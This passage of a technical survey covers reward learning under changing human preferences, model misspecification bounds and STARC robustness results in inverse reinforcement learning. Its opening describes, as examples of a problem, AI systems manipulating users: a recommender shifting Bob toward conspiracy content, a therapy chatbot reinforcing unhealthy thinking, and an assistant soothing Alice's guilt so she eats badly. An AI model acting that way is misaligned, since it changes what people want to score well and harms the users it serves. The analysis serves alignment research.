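One answer is that the user's initial preferences have authority because the system had not yet influenced them. This protects Bob, and it supports Alice's request that her assistant refuse later orders for unhealthy food. But people can start with preferences they would be glad to lose. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns.

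The case for using current preferences is that the person who lives through each moment should decide what is good in it. Using them also respects Alice's freedom to change her mind and order fast food. However, a system that maximises the satisfaction of current preferences can succeed by changing what people want, and a system can achieve low dynamic regret in the same way.

Later preferences are informed by experience. Someone who has finished a difficult course may know better than a new student whether it was worthwhile. But successful manipulation also leaves a person satisfied. If an assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt, she will approve of what the assistant did.

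A counterfactual standard uses what the person would have wanted without the system, which is $g$ in the scalar example. This separates the system's influence from ordinary growth. But preferences that develop without the system aren't necessarily better, since advertisers and friends influence people too, and a tutor or therapist is supposed to change people. The baseline is also hard to define. The random recommendations that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 remove the recommender's strategy but still expose people to content that may change them.

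Others appeal to reflective preferences, which the person would have if she were better informed and had thought carefully. This standard could allow the tutor's influence while ruling out the manipulator's. But nobody can observe these preferences, and people may never reach the state in which they would hold them. Someone also has to decide what counts as good information and careful thought. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes guiding how preferences develop, and accepts that the standards for this guidance are normative choices and not uniquely correct. It concludes that once preferences can change, the goal of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes are improvements.

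The same decision process can describe both harmful and welcome influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with a kind of music he dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would no longer object. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which past or future self should count.

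The disagreement doesn't always affect what a system should do. If feedback doubles a user's preference for brief answers, her original and current preferences both favour them. If an early error has changed the gap from 0.2 to −0.8, the two preferences conflict, and a program then needs different data for each standard. Choices from before deployment reveal the initial preference, and recent choices reveal the current one. Estimating the counterfactual preference requires a comparison group without the system, and estimating the reflective one requires asking people which of their changes they endorse, although the system may have influenced those answers too.

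## Error bounds for well-behaved models of choice

Drift can make a behavioural model wrong, and so can people's biases, even when preferences stay the same. Hong and colleagues ask how accurate a model has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so reward learning would have little hope if tiny errors in the model could ruin the estimate.

### Two measures of model error

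For a situation $s$ and reward weights $\theta$, let $\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)$ be the probabilities with which a person really chooses, and $\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)$ the probabilities under the assumed model. The KL divergence between them measures the model's error in that situation. The worst-case divergence takes the largest value over all situations and all possible rewards:

$$\sup_{\theta,\,s} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)$$

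The weighted divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets, and uses only her true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta_{\text{true}})\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta_{\text{true}})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a user follows the model exactly except on 1% of questions, where the model predicts she will pick the brief answer 88% of the time but she picks it 12% of the time. The worst-case divergence is then at least 1.52, but the weighted one is only 0.015. Hong and colleagues measure the resulting error in the fitted weights by their squared distance from the true ones.

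### How a small bias can ruin the estimate

In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred reward can be very large even when the worst-case divergence is as small as we like. They do so by constructing an adversarial bias, a small deviation from the model designed to make that error as large as possible.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user puts a weight of +2 on warmth, but the program only compares answers that differ in warmth by 0.01. The reward gap is 0.02, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will pick the warmer answer 50.5% of the time. If she also has a slight habit of picking the colder answer, which lowers every gap by 0.04, she picks the warmer answer 49.5% of the time and the fitted weight is −2. The KL divergence is at most 0.0002 whatever her true weight is, but the squared error in the weight is 16. If the answers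 differed in warmth by only 0.001, the same habit would shift the fitted weight by 40, for a squared error of 1,600.

Every construction of this kind needs two very different rewards that lead to nearly the same behaviour. The fit selects the reward whose predictions are closest to the observed choices. The true reward predicts those choices almost perfectly, so the fit can select a very different reward only if that reward predicts them at least as well.

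### Strong log-concavity

The second theorem rules this situation out by assumption. A model is strongly log-concave if the logarithm of its choice probabilities, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards by at least some $c>0$ in every direction. Moving the weights away from the best fit then always makes the data noticeably less likely. Under this condition, the fit $\theta^*$ satisfies

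$$\|\theta^*-\theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times\text{weighted divergence}$$

so halving the model's error halves the bound on the squared reward error.

The proof is short. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected negative log-likelihood per choice, which the fit minimises. Because $\ell$ curves upwards by at least $c$,

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; \ell(\theta^*) + \frac{c}{2}\,\|\theta^*-\theta_{\text{true}}\|^2$$

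The difference $\ell(\theta_{\text{true}})-\ell(\theta^*)$ equals the KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the model at the true weights, minus the divergence at the fitted weights. The second divergence can't be negative, so dropping it proves the theorem.

For a single reward gap $d$, the curvature is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so the factor $2/c$ rises from 8 to 19 to about 300. No positive $c$ works for all gaps, so an analyst has to limit the size of the gaps before using the theorem. Estimates of large gaps really are sensitive to rare slips. If a user's true gap is 10, the model predicts one slip in about 22,000 choices. If she instead slips once in 1,000, the fitted gap is 6.9.

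With several features, a single comparison gives no information about changes in the weights that leave its gap unchanged. The proof requires curvature only on average over the data, so the questions have to vary every feature enough. In the warmth example, $c$ is about 0.000025, and the theorem gives a bound of 16, equal to the actual squared error.

In sequential tasks, the log-likelihood may not even be concave. Suppose a user can accept an answer worth 0 or open a menu that offers a brief answer worth $\theta$ and a long one worth $-\theta$. If she always takes the better item on the menu, opening it is worth $|\theta|$, and under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ she opens it with probability $\sigma(|\theta|)$. A program that has data only on whether she opened the menu can estimate how much she cares about length, but not whether she prefers brief or long answers, because $\theta=2$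 and $\theta=-2$ fit the data equally well.

Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to the condition, so they don't claim that it always holds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call the condition "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues don't say whether to expect it to hold in typical cases. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which most real problems violate.

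### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues draw corollaries for two familiar biases. In one, the person has wrong beliefs about the task's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each state. In the other, she is short-sighted and gives later rewards less weight than the model assumes. In both cases, the size of the bias limits the reward error, provided the log-concavity condition holds.

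How useful this is depends on the constants. For short-sightedness, we can derive a version from first principles. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and $R$. The model assumes that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, but the person uses a smaller factor $\gamma'$. The two then disagree about the value of any action by at most

$$\delta = \frac{R\,(\gamma-\gamma')}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$$

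For a Boltzmann chooser, a disagreement of this size produces a KL divergence of at most $\beta^2\delta^2/8$. The theorem then implies that the fitted weights are within $\beta\delta/(2\sqrt c)$ of the true weights.

If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the person uses 0.89, $\delta$ is at most $0.9R$. If the model assumes 0.99 and the person uses 0.98, it can reach $50R$. The bias is 0.01 in both cases, but in the second it applies to a much longer future. Small biases can therefore cause large errors even under a proportional bound, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that even a mildly wrong discount factor or model of the dynamics can lead to very large errors.

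### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the theory in three gridworlds, which are small maps that a simulated person crosses square by square, and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They knew the reward behind each simulated demonstration, so they could compare the error in the behavioural model with the error in the inferred reward. More accurate models led to more accurate rewards, which supported the second theorem. This is encouraging about ordinary biases in these tasks, but it doesn't contradict the first theorem, because a bias chosen for its psychological plausibility is unlikely to be the most damaging one.

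They also used a demonstrator who was still learning the task, and a cloned policy, which is a program trained to imitate the recorded actions of 10 people. The cloned policy has biases that no researcher designed. But nobody can observe what those people privately wanted, so a test like this can only measure reward error against the goal of the assigned task.

The researchers froze each partly trained policy before collecting data from it, so the behaviour within any one dataset was stationary. The learning demonstrator is therefore a test of a constant kind of clumsiness, not of change over time.

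*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated a demonstrator with a fixed reward who improved after each recorded pass through a 5-by-5 gridworld. The inference program started with a probability of 4% on each of 25 possible rewards. When it wrongly assumed a stationary Boltzmann demonstrator, the probability of the true reward was still barely above 4% after 181 passes. The earliest passes distorted the inference most, which supports the common practice of letting people train before recording them.

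When the program knew that the demonstrator was learning, it did much better, even when it assumed the wrong setting for how the demonstrator learned. In one case, the true setting was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability of the true reward reached at least 20% for every assumed setting from 0 to 0.8. Learning can also make behaviour more informative. In one task, a stationary Boltzmann demonstrator behaves identically under four different rewards, but Giles and Chan could identify the true reward from how a learner's behaviour changed.

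### The same bound under drift

Hong and colleagues' proof carries over to changing preferences with little work, though they don't apply their theorem to that case. The proof uses only the curvature of the fitted model and doesn't require the person's behaviour to come from a constant reward. The derivation for a single pair is below, followed by an example with invented numbers.

When preferences drift, there is no single true gap, so we pick a reference gap $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, which can be the initial, average or current one. Let $\bar p$ be the choice probability averaged over time and $\Delta^*$ the gap that the fit approaches. If the log-likelihood has curvature of at least $c$ between the fit and the reference, the same argument gives

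$$(\Delta^*-\Delta_{\text{ref}})^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D\big(\bar p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The squared distance is also at least $8D$, because the curvature of the logistic log-likelihood is at most ¼ and, for a single pair, the fit matches $\bar p$ exactly.

The table applies both bounds to the user whose gap is +2 for 70% of the data and −2 for the rest, with gaps limited to ±2. Her fitted gap is 0.63 and $c$ is 0.105.

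| Reference gap | KL divergence | Lower bound | Squared error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, +2 | 0.176 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Average, +0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Current, −2 | 0.786 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 15 |

The upper bound is useful for the average gap, since it places the fit within 0.25 of the average. It adds almost no information about the current gap, because two gaps between −2 and 2 can't differ by more than 4, which already rules out a squared error above 16. The lower bound is more informative for the current gap, because it shows that the fit must be at least 2.5 away from what the user wants now.

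To use these bounds, we need to know $\bar p$ and the reference gap, and someone who knows both could calculate the error directly. A weaker version needs only a limit on how far preferences moved. The KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of the averaged choices is at most the average of the divergences at each date. The divergence between two logistic probabilities is in turn at most one eighth of the squared difference between their gaps. Together these give

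$$(\Delta^*-\Delta_{\text{ref}})^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{4c}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\Delta_t-\Delta_{\text{ref}})^2$$

If a user's gap drifted steadily by 0.2 within the range ±2, the error bound places the fit within 0.18 of her current gap. The actual distance is about 0.1.

For one pair this adds little, because the fit can't leave the range of her past gaps anyway. With several features the fit can leave that range, and the bound still holds if we replace the gaps with those of the questions asked. In the earlier example, the fit gives warmth a weight of 4 although the user is indifferent to it. The squared error from her current weights is 16, and the bound is about 76. The bound is loose because the questions hardly separate brevity from warmth, which lowers $c$ to 0.02.

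### When the wrong model is worse than no inference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, were much more pessimistic about standard models. They simulated people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, by altering the equation that defines optimal behaviour, one part at a time. Their main tests used 20 randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 2 actions each. A program used up to 30 steps of behaviour to update the probabilities of 64 possible rewards. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability assigned to the true reward.

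When the program treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its log loss could be worse than that of its prior alone. The harm from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. Chan and colleagues confirmed the harm in a simulated driving task.

They illustrate the problem with a gridworld that has a large reward at the top and a small one at the bottom. A short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the large reward from where she stands, so she walks to the small one. A Boltzmann chooser would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a program that models her as a Boltzmann chooser infers that the two rewards are close in size.

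These results are consistent with the second theorem, which allows large errors when biases are large, as some of these are. The two papers also measure different things. Log loss is high when a program is confident in a wrong answer, and confidence grows with the number of observations even if the distance between the two rewards is small. In an invented example, a program considers only gaps of 1 and 0.5 and initially gives them equal probability. The true gap is 1, but a bias makes the user choose as if it were 0.7. After 1,000 choices, the odds against the true gap are typically about 160 to 1, and the log loss has risen from 0.7 to 5.1, although the two gaps differ by only 0.5.

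In Chan and colleagues' simulations, programs that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann choice. Correctly modelled biases could even reveal more than rational behaviour would, because biased people sometimes act differently under two rewards that would lead a rational person to do the same thing. By analogy, a model that lets preferences drift at the wrong speed might still beat one that rules out drift, but the simulations didn't test this because they kept rewards fixed.

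A program can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheap pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

How much this matters varies widely. In their gridworld simulations, the median loss was zero for every type of error, and under certain symmetry conditions the harmful and helpful cases cancel on average. The worst type arises when the person couldn't choose the best option, the robot thinks she could, and she had options the robot doesn't know about. Her choice may then be the worst option on the robot's list, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. The average loss for this type was 2.06, compared with 0.23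 and about zero for the two most similar types.

### What distance between rewards leaves out

The bounds above limit how far the fitted weights are from some reference, but two estimates at the same distance can lead to very different behaviour. In the 70/30 example, the fitted gap of 0.63 is 2.63 away from the current gap of −2, and so is an estimate of −4.63. A program that used −4.63 would always give the user the long answers she now wants, whereas one that used 0.63 never would.

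Skalse and Abate point out that the distance can be arbitrarily large between rewards that rank all policies identically, and arbitrarily small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks the options. A reward with only tiny gaps between options is close to its own negative, but a program that maximises one picks the worst option under the other. Skalse and Abate therefore replace this distance with one based on how rewards order policies.

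A program that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at most twice its largest estimation error. That bound is in units of reward, which comparisons don't determine, so confusing two tiny rewards can still matter. A gap of 0.01 with a β of 200 affects a user's choices as much as a gap of 2 with a β of 1, so a program that gets the sign of either gap wrong will disappoint her just as often.

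## Worst-case results for inverse reinforcement learning

Between 2022 and 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model are safe in IRL, whatever the person wants. With the most common noisy-choice models, any error in β is safe. But these models give no guarantee when behaviour differs slightly from the model, or when the program is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or where their actions lead.

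### A distance that compares rankings

To state such a guarantee, we need a measure of how far the learned reward is from the true one. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance (short for standardised reward comparison), which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*. Unlike the ordinary distance, it accounts for how rewards rank policies. It first removes everything in a reward that doesn't affect the ranking.

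Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that only three kinds of change, alone or combined, leave the ranking of all policies intact:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping moves reward between steps. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any path these additions cancel, except for the starting state's number, which no policy can affect.
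- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action but keeps the action's expected reward the same.

To calculate the STARC distance, take all the versions of a reward that shaping and redistribution can produce, and pick the smallest one, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. Call it $c(R)$. Divide it by its length, so that scaling no longer matters. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the results:

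$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

In an invented example, an assistant repeatedly picks one of three styles, A, B or C, and the situation never changes. Shaping can then only add the same constant to all three rewards, so the smallest version is the one with a mean of zero. The table compares several rewards with the one in the top row.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Smallest version | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
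|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5 | 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 900, 700, 500 | 200, 0, −200 | 1,233 | 0 |
| 7.01, 7, 6.99 | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 2.81 | 0 |
| 9, 5, 7 | 2, −2, 0 | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| 6.99, 7, 7.01 | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | 2.84 | 1 |

The distance between two rewards is the sine of half the angle between them. It is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, meaning rewards at right angles, but by their formula such rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, corresponding to an angle of 60 degrees, as when B and C swap places in the table.

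Suppose a program picks one policy over another because it scores higher under the learned reward. Its loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. The worst such loss is also at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. An older measure called EPIC lacks these properties and can put two rewards almost as far apart as possible when they differ only by redistribution.

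### What it takes to be robust

Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the program assumes and $g$ the rule that the person really follows. Each turns a reward into a policy. If her true reward is $R^*$, the program sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ ε-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

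1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\varepsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\varepsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ produces is one that $f$ can also produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different functions.

Condition 1 guarantees that the program ends up within ε of the true reward. Condition 2 requires the same accuracy when the model is correct. It excludes cases in which the person's behaviour happens to avoid the pairs of rewards that the model confuses. Without condition 3, the program might be given a policy that no reward explains, and what it then learned would depend on the algorithm. Condition 4 requires the model to be wrong.

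The characterisation theorem covers any $f$ that gives two rewards the same policy only if their distance is zero. Such a model is ε-robust to $g$ exactly when $g\neq f$ and

$$g(R)=f(t(R)) \quad\text{with}\quad d(R,t(R))\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } R$$

In other words, the person must behave just as the model predicts for some slightly different reward $t(R)$. The program takes her behaviour at face value and learns $t(R)$, so its error is the distance between $R$ and $t(R)$. For ε = 0.1, the change from $R$ to $t(R)$ may turn the standardised reward by at most 11.5 degrees. (The paper's own formula allows only half this angle, because its proof omits the factor ½ in the distance.)

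The theorem applies to the Boltzmann model and to the maximal causal entropy model, in which people trade off reward against keeping their behaviour random. It doesn't apply to the model of a perfectly optimal person, which fails condition 2 for small ε even when it is correct, because someone who always picks A reveals nothing about how she ranks B and C.

An error in β passes the test because it only rescales the learned reward. If a person acts with β = 2 and the program assumes β = 1, it learns a reward twice as large as the true one. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the STARC distance is zero however wrong β is. The same is true of an error in the weight on randomness in the causal entropy model.

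Skalse and Abate prove that if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. If the reward only has to identify the best policy, the person may follow any rule that gives every action a positive probability and makes the best action the most likely in every state. A later summary, also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an epsilon-greedy person, who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to an incorrect reward, which is true of the full ranking but overstated for the best policy.

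*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for people whose behaviour fits some reward close to their true one. In its setting, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. The result includes cases where the person has a different β.

### Slightly different behaviour

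Researchers rarely know how a person departs from a model, so they might hope for a more general guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one if her behaviour is always close to what the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee holds exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Otherwise, two very different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour. A person who behaved under each reward as the model predicts for the other would depart only slightly from the model, but the program would learn the wrong reward.

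They then show that no continuous behavioural model has this property for any ε below 1, however small the deviation. In a continuous model, such as the Boltzmann model, tiny changes in the reward lead to tiny changes in behaviour. Suppose the three styles have rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser picks them with probabilities of 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%. Reversing the rewards reverses these probabilities, so none changes by as much as one percentage point. Yet the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1. Smaller rewards make the two policies as similar as we like.

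The theorem still applies if we exclude small rewards by requiring every reward to have a minimum size. Adding 10 to each style's reward gives 10.01, 10 and 9.99, or 9.99, 10 and 10.01 in the reversed case. Both sets of rewards are now large, but the differences between the styles are as small as before.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a program with the wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to learn the right optimal policies. Their later work proves that even a small error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the learned reward, although they had presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. The result covers any behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann and causal entropy models, in any environment where actions affect the next state. If the discount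 factor is wrong at all, such a model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

The paper explains this with a three-state environment in which a person can go from the start to the goal either directly or through a stop. The numbers here are invented.

| Reward | Straight to goal | Start to stop | Stop to goal | Detour's value at γ = 0.90 | At γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
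| Large stakes | 1 | −90 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

The two rewards differ by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.90, so a person who discounts at 0.90 behaves identically under both. At 0.89, the detour is better than the straight route under the reward with small stakes and worse under the one with large stakes. The person has only one choice to make, so the STARC distance is 0 at 0.90 and 1 at 0.89. A smaller error in the discount factor causes the same reversal only if the stakes are larger. If the factors are 0.90 and 0.8999, the detour has to give a reward of about −7,200 and then one of about 8,000.

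Such errors are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely.

We can derive from the Boltzmann model, however, that the harm depends on how the program uses the reward. The program picks a reward that explains the observed choices under its own discount factor. If it then plans in the same environment with the same factor, the action with the highest value is the one the person took most often, which is also the best one by her own discounting, so the error in the reward cancels the error in the discount factor. The errors no longer cancel when a developer corrects the discount factor without refitting the reward, or moves the reward to a new environment. Even a correct behavioural model can't guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work under other discount factors or dynamics.

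### Slightly wrong consequences

A similar theorem covers the transition model, which describes where each action leads. The theorem applies when the behavioural model ignores redistribution, as does any model that depends only on expected rewards. Again, no error is small enough to guarantee an ε below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate's example is a grid. A person who moves right on dry ground always lands on the square to the right. On slippery ground she may also slide, and lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. The other directions work in the same way. The following numbers fit their description:

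| Reward for landing | Directly right | Diagonally right | Directly left | Diagonally left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to go right | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wants to land diagonally | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

On slippery ground, moving right is worth 1 under both rewards, since $(-1+2+2)/3=1$. Moving left is worth −1 under both, and moving up or down is worth 0, so nobody can tell from behaviour there which reward the person has. On dry ground, the person never lands diagonally, and the two rewards favour opposite moves.

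Letting rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state, can avoid this example but isn't enough in general. The expected effect of potential shaping also depends on where actions lead, so two such rewards can be equivalent under one transition model and different under another.

### Pooled behaviour under drift

Skalse and Abate assume that one reward generates all the behaviour, so the application to drift below is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results. The numbers in it are invented.

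If a person follows the policy $\pi_t$ at time $t$, the pooled data show

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_t w_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)$$

where $w_t(s)$ is the share of her visits to state $s$ that fell at time $t$. Even if every $\pi_t$ fits the Boltzmann model perfectly, no single reward of hers produced the mixture. We therefore again measure errors against a reference, such as her initial or current reward.

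The mixture may not match any policy the model allows, which breaks condition 3. For example, someone who always takes the best action but changes her mind after 70% of the data seems to split her choices 70 to 30. A model of optimal behaviour that breaks ties evenly can't produce that split. A Boltzmann model whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features often can't match the mixture either.

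If the Boltzmann model can give each action in each state its own reward, then every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is a Boltzmann policy for some reward, as Skalse and Abate note. The model therefore fits the pooled data perfectly, and the drift can't be detected from that data.

Suppose a user values styles A, B and C at 4, 1 and 0 for the first 70% of the data and at −4, −1 and 0 for the rest. She sees all three each time and picks one with β = 1. Overall, she picks A 66% of the time, B 11% and C 23%. The Boltzmann model reproduces these figures exactly, but it ranks A over C over B, an order she never held. The learned reward is 0.32 from her initial reward and 0.95 from her current one.

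Drift preserves the full ranking only if it has the same effect as changing β. The pooled log-odds between any two actions must equal the difference between their values under the reference reward, multiplied by a positive constant that is the same in every state. With a single choice between two options, this happens whenever the fitted gap has the same sign as the gap under the reference reward. If a user's gap is +2 for the first 70% of the data and −2 for the rest, the fit is the same as if her β had fallen from 1 to 0.31. The fitted reward then has a STARC distance of 0 from her initial reward and 1 from her current reward.

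With more choices, the condition rarely holds exactly, even if only the person's consistency changes. Suppose β is 2 in half the data and 0.5 in the other half. The program then estimates a gap of 1 as 1.11 and a gap of 2 as 1.79. It would rank two improvements of 1, worth 2.21 in total, above a single improvement of 2, though the person values them equally.

If only the best policy matters, the condition is easier to meet. The action the person took most often in each state must be the best under the reference reward. The pooled fit for the three styles ranks A first, which is correct for the initial reward but not for the current one, under which C is best.

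### How stability and instability can both hold

Hong and colleagues prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, while Skalse and Abate find that arbitrarily small model errors can reverse the ranking. Both results are correct, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are only 0.03 away from their reversal by this measure, so a program that confuses the two makes only a small error. The same mistake is the largest possible error under the STARC distance.

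Their theorem also assumes strong log-concavity, which the three-state example violates. At γ = 0.90, moving from small to large stakes does not change behaviour, so the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, the constant $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem is useful for families of rewards that exclude such directions, for instance when a few well-chosen features determine the reward. Skalse and Abate's discount and transition theorems cover all possible rewards.

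Hong and colleagues' bound averages the model's error over the situations a person meets, under her actual reward. ε-robustness requires the same limit to work for every reward she might have had. For any one reward with clear differences between actions, a small enough change in Boltzmann behaviour does little harm. If a user's reward gap is 2, her probability of choosing the better action has to fall from 88% to below 50% before the program gets the sign of the gap wrong. If her gap is 0.02, a fall of half a percentage point is enough. The perturbation theorem holds because no single limit works for all gaps.

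Bounds on average error also exist for correctly specified models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the average error in the recovered reward into a part due to the estimated policy and a part due to the estimated long-run values. The first part grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it can be ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.90. Even when the average error is small, the recovered reward can still give the wrong ranking.

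We can connect the two kinds of distance from first principles. Suppose the learned reward is within an ordinary distance $e$ of the true reward, and the smallest version of the true reward has length $m>e$. Removing shaping and redistribution never moves two rewards further apart, so the angle between them is at most $\arcsin(e/m)$ and

$$d \le \sin\left(\tfrac12\arcsin\frac{e}{m}\right)\approx\frac{e}{2m}$$

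With $e=0.2$ and $m=2$, the STARC distance is at most 0.05. A stability theorem therefore guarantees that the ranking holds when its error bound is small compared with the differences that matter to the person.

### Whether the worst cases matter

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail their definition, even if most rewards cause no trouble. The bad pairs can look contrived. Some consist of rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate concede people are unlikely to have and programs are unlikely to learn. Others involve very large negative and positive rewards that almost cancel.

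Both kinds of worst case are more likely than they look. Behaviour that looks almost random can also come from a strong preference with a very low β. And people often give up a lot now for a slightly larger benefit later, such as when they study for a degree or save for retirement. Whether the sacrifice is worth it can depend on a small difference in the discount factor.

If two rewards lead to identical behaviour, the data can't distinguish them either, so a program can choose between them only by using an assumption it had from the start. A preference for small rewards would make it choose the small stakes in the three-state example, which is wrong if the person faces the large ones.

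Some restrictions on the rewards can help. The perturbation theorem still holds if we set a minimum on a reward's ordinary size, because shaping can make a tiny reward large. Its proof doesn't cover a minimum on the size of the smallest version $c(R)$, which has that shaping removed. If we also set a maximum, we can derive a guarantee for the Boltzmann model. Different smallest versions always produce different policies, and a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. So for every ε there is some size of deviation below which the learned reward stays within ε, though that size may be tiny.

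The maximum is also necessary. A person picks the first option practically every time whether the rewards are 0, −50 and −100 or 0, −100 and −50, even though these two sets of rewards are 0.5 apart. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) similarly finds that when a program plans for the worst reward compatible with the behaviour it has seen, the loss can become infinite whatever the program does unless the rewards are bounded.

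Bounding the rewards also makes the discount theorem's worst case less severe in the three-state example. If no reward exceeds 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the detour's value by at most 0.1, so it can reverse only close decisions. In longer tasks, the same error can have a much larger effect.

Skalse and Abate argue that under a more extreme restriction, where only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is right if actions have deterministic outcomes. But if a quick route reaches the reward with probability 50% and a route one step longer reaches it with probability 90%, which route is optimal depends on the discount factor.

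Every restriction risks excluding the true reward. Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version that makes this risk explicit. Suppose the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with probability 95%, the program always picks a reward from that set when one fits, and the model is ε-robust on that set. Then the learned reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 95%. The difficult part is finding a set that is likely to contain the true reward and has no bad pairs.

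A more realistic behavioural model may not remove the problem. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so a delay matters more to them when it is close. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that behaviour is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy for such people. Other data may help more. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, and they suggest combining behaviour with other sources of information.

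Restricting the rewards offers less protection against drift. The user who valued three styles at 4, 1 and 0 and later reversed her preferences had moderate rewards throughout, with no discounting, and the model was correct every day, but the pooled fit still gave a ranking she never held.

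## Simulations with a known change in preferences

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO, their version of DPO that gives recent data more weight, on preference changes they designed themselves. They first used a small artificial problem and then a language model.

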